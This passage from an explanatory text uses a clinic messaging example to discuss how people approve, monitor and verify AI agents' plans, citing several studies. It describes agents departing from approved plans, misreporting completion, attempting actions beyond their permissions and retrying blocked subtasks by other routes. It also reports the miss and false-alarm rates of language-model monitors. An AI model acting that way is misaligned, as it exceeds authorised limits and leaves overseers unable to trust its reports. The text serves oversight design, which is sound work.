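Suppose 12 of the clinic's 200 overdue patients have opted out. The gate before F could show the manager the following information.

| Information | Correct plan | Faulty plan |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's rule | No messages to patients who opted out | No messages to patients who opted out |
| Recipients | 188 | 200 |
| Source of the recipient list | D | C |
| Result of the opt-out check | 12 removed, and F uses this result | 12 removed, but F does not use this result |
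| Drafts | 200 | 200 |

Without the rows on the source and the opt-out check, the faulty plan looks tidier because it has as many drafts as recipients. In the correct plan, 12 drafts have no recipient, since E writes the messages from A's list before anyone applies the opt-outs. A manager who checked only that the totals matched might send back the correct plan and approve the faulty one.

Checking a sample of recipients would be less reliable than checking where the list came from. If the manager compared 20 random recipients from the faulty plan with the opt-out register, there would be a 27% chance that the sample included none of the 12. The row giving C as the source reveals the problem, provided the manager knows that the list should come from D. Sampling is still useful for the texts, because the graph cannot show whether a draft is accurate or polite.

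The manager also needs to know what the agent assumed and what it failed to find. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people valued the checklist of assumptions, which could have revealed a guess like the one about the aquarium's youth price. A useful entry for the clinic would be "12 patients have no recorded opt-out choice, and the agent treated them as willing to receive messages".

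A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 other participants an interface that linked requirements and assumptions to the record of the agent's work. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 of 48 using an ordinary display, and took less time to recognise wrong answers. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 using the ordinary display. The interface's green ticks may have contributed, because they appeared beside every requirement the agent claimed to have completed, even when the claim was false.

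The clinic's gate should therefore take its entries from the executor's record of which subtask supplied each input, not from the agent's summary. This record can also have gaps. In their user study, Hossain and colleagues assumed that every statement of the consequence was correct. When they tested the monitor that would have to supply these statements, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. The manager at least knows to look further after an "unknown", whereas a missed violation looks the same as a safe request.

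## When the work done differs from the plan approved

When a manager approves the clinic plan, the work it describes has not happened yet. The run can differ from the plan because the planner changes the graph, a subtask turns out to contain a plan of its own, or an agent does something other than its assigned subtask.

Suppose the opt-out register stops responding and D fails. To finish the job, a planner could delete D and let F take its recipients from C. The manager approved the correct plan, but the clinic would now be running one with the faulty plan's error. Changes during a run can also be large. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) presents an executor that adds subtasks to a DAG while it runs. In the paper's main example, a user asks for several checks on a computer, such as its disk usage and known security flaws. The planner's graph had one tool call and the run made ten, so anyone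 who approved that graph would have seen only one of those calls.

In a second case, the graph stays the same, but the agent assigned to C writes its own plan for the task. It searches the clinic's database, sends the names of patients without a current number to an outside directory, and merges the results. The manager saw only "Look up contact details". C still takes A's list and returns contacts, so the manager can't tell from the rest of the plan that the agent used the directory.

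In a third case, the agent on D finds the register offline, filters the list with last month's copy, and reports that it has removed the patients who opted out. Every subtask and arrow matches the approved plan, but patients who opted out this month will get a message.

Runs can differ even when the graph stays the same. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype that records agents' actions, graph changes and approvals. In one of its test jobs, a research assistant, the graph never changed, but 25 runs produced 22 different records.

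### Comparing the two graphs

A program can detect the first kind of departure by comparing the approved graph with the new one:

1. Match the subtasks by identifier and list those the planner has added, removed or changed. A new tool or permission counts as a change, even if the description is the same.
2. List the arrows that the planner has added or removed.
3. Follow the arrows forward from every change to find all the subtasks it could affect.
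4. Mark any subtask whose result has gained or lost a user.
5. Rerun the static checks, because, as Agentproof's developers warn, a proof about one graph does not cover a changed one.
6. Ask for approval again if the change affects a rule or an irreversible step.

The first step fails if the planner gives an old identifier to new work. KAIJU avoids this by adding a new subtask for each repair and never rerunning the failed one. The new subtask has its own identifier and a field that names the subtask it replaces, so a reviewer can trace each repair to the original failure.

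Suppose B fails and the planner replaces it with B2. The search forward from B2 finds E, F and G, but not A, C or D. The table shows how two versions of B2 affect the approvals the manager has already given and one of the clinic's rules.

| Approval or rule | B2 fetches another guidance page | B2 is an online service that receives A's list |
|---|---|---|
| Export of the list for use inside the clinic | Survives | Lapses |
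| Recipients from D | Survives | Survives |
| Texts from E | Lapses | Lapses |
| Sending by F | Lapses | Lapses |
| Every path from C to F passes through D | Passes | Passes |

The first row shows why step 4 is necessary. A forward search does not reach A, because A comes before the change. But the manager approved the export on the assumption that the list would stay in the clinic, and the new arrow from A to B2 breaks that assumption. Step 4 also helps if the planner replaces the arrow from D to F with one from C to F, because the manager's approval of D's list would otherwise seem unaffected.

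Step 6 needs care because A to E are all ancestors of F. If every change that reaches an irreversible step required a separate approval, the manager would have to approve all changes except those to G. Many of these approvals are unnecessary if there is a gate just before F. When B fails at minute 2, the manager has not seen any texts yet and will review the new ones at the gate anyway. The gate only has to show that their source has changed.

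A change after the gate has opened is more serious. Suppose the manager approves the messages at minute 10 and someone then notices that the guidance page is out of date. Fetching another page and drafting again takes eight minutes, so F starts at minute 18, and the manager has to read the new texts first. The approval of D's list is still valid after the comparison, but the list is now at least nine minutes old instead of one, and a patient could have opted out since then. If the manager replied the next morning, D should run again.

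The executor can enforce this by storing a fingerprint of the approved list and texts, a short code computed from them that changes if they do. F sends only if the current list and texts still produce the same fingerprint, so the approval holds if the new page leads to exactly the same drafts. The executor must also stop actions that an agent began to prepare before the change. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a version number that goes up whenever the user edits the task. The system discards any proposed action with an older number, though it can't recall one already sent to an application.

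### Limits that apply to every version of the plan

Comparing graphs does not help with the plan inside C, because the executor may never receive that plan as a graph. One solution is to require C's agent to submit the plan before acting. The program then replaces C with the three smaller steps and runs the same checks, which show that the step sending names to the directory adds a new destination for private data. Another solution is to limit what C's agent can do, whatever plan it writes.

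Luo and Leon-Garcia propose setting such limits in advance in the application's specification. The specification states which tools each agent may use and whether it may start sub-agents and, if so, how many, of which types, and how many levels deep. It also lists the changes to the graph allowed during a run. A sub-agent gets only the permissions its own task needs, not everything its parent has. The component that coordinates the agents, which may be a language model, can propose a change, but a separate program with fixed rules compares the proposal with the specification before the change takes effect. Only someone with separate authority can change the specification.

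In 25 test runs of each of three jobs, the prototype by design showed every agent all the tools in the application. The agents proposed 56, 45 and 86 actions outside their permissions, and the prototype carried out none of them. These counts show that agents will try to use tools they can see, even without permission, though Luo and Leon-Garcia say the counts are not a security evaluation.

KAIJU has both a review between stages and a safety check, but these are separate. Between groups of subtasks, a language model reads the results and decides whether to continue, stop or add more subtasks. The safety check is ordinary code that runs before every tool call, including calls that the model has just added. For a tool t with arguments p and a user u, it requires

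t ∈ S, I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c), and C(t, p, u) = allow

S is the set of tools the job may use. I is the call's impact, which the tool's author rates as 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. σ is the highest impact allowed by whoever started the job, and c is a separate ceiling for the tool. C is the answer from an outside service that holds the organisation's rules. The language model sets none of these values.

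If the clinic started its job with σ = 1, this check would block a version of D that deleted patients from the contact database. It would probably allow the faulty plan, because F uses the same tool with the same impact whichever list it reads. The outside service could still catch the error, since it receives the call's arguments and could compare the recipients with the opt-out register. The impact scale also gives little information about what the clinic can undo. A tool author who counted sending as writing would rate it the same as saving a draft.

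When the check blocks a call, KAIJU reports to the model only that the subtask failed. Guerin and Guerin argue that this stops a model from learning where the limits are and working around them. But KAIJU looks for another way to do a failed subtask, and it would do the same after a refusal. If the clinic blocked the outside directory, the next attempt might be a web search for the same patients. The check would examine that search too, but to block it, the clinic's rule has to cover sending patients' names anywhere, not just to one directory.

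An operator can interrupt KAIJU with a message. Subtasks that are already running finish, and the others wait. A language model then reads the message and decides whether to continue, stop or change the plan. The clinic would need a separate stop control that does not depend on a model's interpretation.

### Comparing the record of the work with the plan

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do the wrong work, as D does with last month's register. Detecting this requires a record of what the agent did and a way to judge whether it was the right work.

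*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as judges. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. Each judge reads the log of a run, which contains the agents' instructions, messages and tool calls, and checks for a particular kind of failure. The plan adherence judge checks whether the actions correspond to each step of the plan. Other judges assess things such as plan quality, tool choice and wasted work.

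The main test used logs from a research agent that answers questions by searching the web. Human experts had marked 281 errors in 59 of these logs. Together, six judges based on Claude Sonnet 4 found 267 of the errors, or 95%, and gave the correct location for 241. A single judge that looked for everything at once found at most 154. People decided whether a judge had found each error. When a language model did this grading instead, the share of tool-calling errors counted as found with the same prompt fell from 96.9% to 78.6%.

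The plan adherence judge found 58 of the 65 errors that involved departing from a plan. Four of the seven it missed were in the most serious category. Its precision was 0.52, meaning that about half of the items it flagged were not departures from a plan. The published accuracy figures fit only if Jia and colleagues calculated precision over the 281 marked errors alone. If so, those other items were errors of different kinds, and the test does not show how often the judge would object to correct work.

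A plan adherence score would not protect the clinic from the faulty plan, because an agent that followed that plan exactly would get full marks. The judge also accepts steps from a revised plan, so if the planner deleted D and the agents followed the new version, they would score well. To detect the deletion, the clinic would have to give the judge the plan that the manager approved. In two of the three sets of logs that Jia and colleagues studied, the agents had not recorded an explicit plan, so the adherence judge could not be used.

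Long logs are also hard to review because the evidence for one decision may be spread over many messages. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) organise the log into a graph before a language model reads it. A rule-based program groups each request with the actions and responses that follow from it, links related groups, and keeps a reference to the original text of every item. The model then looks for decisions that the user should check.

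One test by Sun and colleagues uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitoring model receives only the part of each session before the objection. To measure false alarms, Sun and colleagues combined 50 of these sessions with 50 that contained nothing the user needed to check.

| Monitoring model | Input | Problems detected | False alarms |
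|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original log | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Graph | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Original log | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Graph | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Original log | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Graph | 54% | 16% |

The graph helped all three models, but none is reliable enough to replace a reviewer. With the graph, GLM-5.3 still missed 23 of the 50 problems. Luna missed only three, but it also flagged 42 of the 50 harmless sessions, so its warnings are of little use for identifying which sessions need attention.

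Another test more closely resembles D's use of an old register. Sun and colleagues made five changes to each of 100 programs so that the programs no longer matched their documentation but still passed all their existing tests. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the graph raised the score for locating the changed code from 0.46 to 0.67, but the score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60. So a monitor may point a reviewer to the right place without being able to explain the problem.

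Sun and colleagues also added the method to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with a review that compares the work with the original plan whenever a tool fails or the agent changes its approach. In one case, a fallback after a failure had altered how an experiment chose its random numbers. Codex found the change during the review, told the user and restored the original method. Codex reviewed its own work, and the five published cases do not show how many departures it would miss.

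### Evidence that a subtask is done

An agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence because it comes from the same reasoning as the work. If the agent on D treats last month's register as good enough, it will also count its job as done. In another of the Codex cases, all tests of a connection to an online service passed, but they did not show that the connection worked, because they had reused a stored response and never contacted the service.

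Evidence is better when it describes the current run and comes from a source the agent does not control. Most of the clinic's subtasks can produce such evidence.

| Subtask | Agent's report | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Exported 200 patients" | The database's log of the query and the number of records returned |
| B | "Fetched the guidance" | A saved copy of the page with the time of the request |
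| D | "Removed 12 patients" | A new comparison of D's list with today's register |
| F | "Sent 188 messages" | The message service's own list of recipients |

D's list needs two checks against the register. Nobody on the list should appear in the register, and every patient D removed should appear in it. An empty list would pass the first check but fail the second. A log entry showing that D opened the register would be weaker evidence, since D could have opened it and ignored its contents. E is the hardest to check, because a stored draft proves that E wrote something but not that its advice is right.

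Yang and colleagues build this kind of check into a system for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. The user specifies the results the agent should produce and the facts it must leave alone. A separate verifier then looks at new screenshots and accepts the task only if

the observed state satisfies the desired state, and the observed state satisfies the preserved state.

For the clinic, the desired state might be that every eligible patient has a reminder. The preserved state would be that no patient who opted out has a message and all appointments are unchanged. Neither state is defined in terms of D or C, so this check would expose both the faulty plan and a departure from the correct one. But for messages, the check has to run on the recipient list before F starts.

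The test had 36 tasks, and a separate program with access to the applications' true data checked the results. All systems used GPT-5.6 Sol. Yang and colleagues' system met every requirement in 21 of the 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from the screen and 17 for one that planned first. The direct agent often reported success before an application had saved its changes, and the planning agent sometimes altered neighbouring fields when it replanned. The three-task lead over the direct agent could be due to chance, and Yang and colleagues' system took 2.2 times as long.

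The verifier in Yang and colleagues' system does not see the executor's reasoning, but both roles use the same model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two roles may make the same mistakes. In the clinic, a database query could compare D's list with the register without a language model. People trusted Yang and colleagues' system more than a chat interface in a study where the results of the work were the same, so their higher trust does not mean that they were better at telling good work from bad.

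### When to ask again

Asking for approval after every departure from the plan would remove much of the benefit of an agent that can adapt. Guerin and Guerin describe an astronomy calculation that needed a Python library missing from the computer. An agent working step by step stopped after 12 seconds to ask the user what to do, while KAIJU tried another method and finished in 31.7 seconds. KAIJU's response was clearly more useful in that case, but stopping to ask would be right if the missing resource were the clinic's opt-out register.

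Too many requests also wear reviewers down. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's busiest test job, managing a supply chain, the prototype asked for approval 9.3 times per run, and a script approved every request. A person taking 33 seconds per decision, the time Hossain and colleagues measured, would spend about five minutes on each run.

The clinic could decide in advance how to treat each kind of change.

| Change | Response |
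|---|---|
| Fetching the guidance page again, or using another page from an approved list | Record it |
| Taking guidance from a page not on the list | Show it at the gate before F |
| Giving an agent a new tool, or adding a second sending step | Ask before the change takes effect |
| Sending patient data to a new destination | Ask before the change takes effect |
| Removing D, or letting F read C's list | Reject it |

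The last row specifies rejection because a manager in a hurry should not be able to waive the opt-out rule with the same click that accepts a new web page. If the clinic wants to change the rule, someone with authority over it can do so separately.

Asking the manager does not always have to delay the work. Suppose B fails at minute 2, the planner proposes a page not on the list, and the manager takes until minute 5 to decide whether to allow it. If B2 waits for the answer, the job ends at minute 15. If B2 starts at once and only F waits, the job still ends at minute 12, though a refusal would waste two minutes of fetching and one of drafting. The clinic can take that risk with a public page but not with the online service, which would already have the patient list by the time the manager refused.
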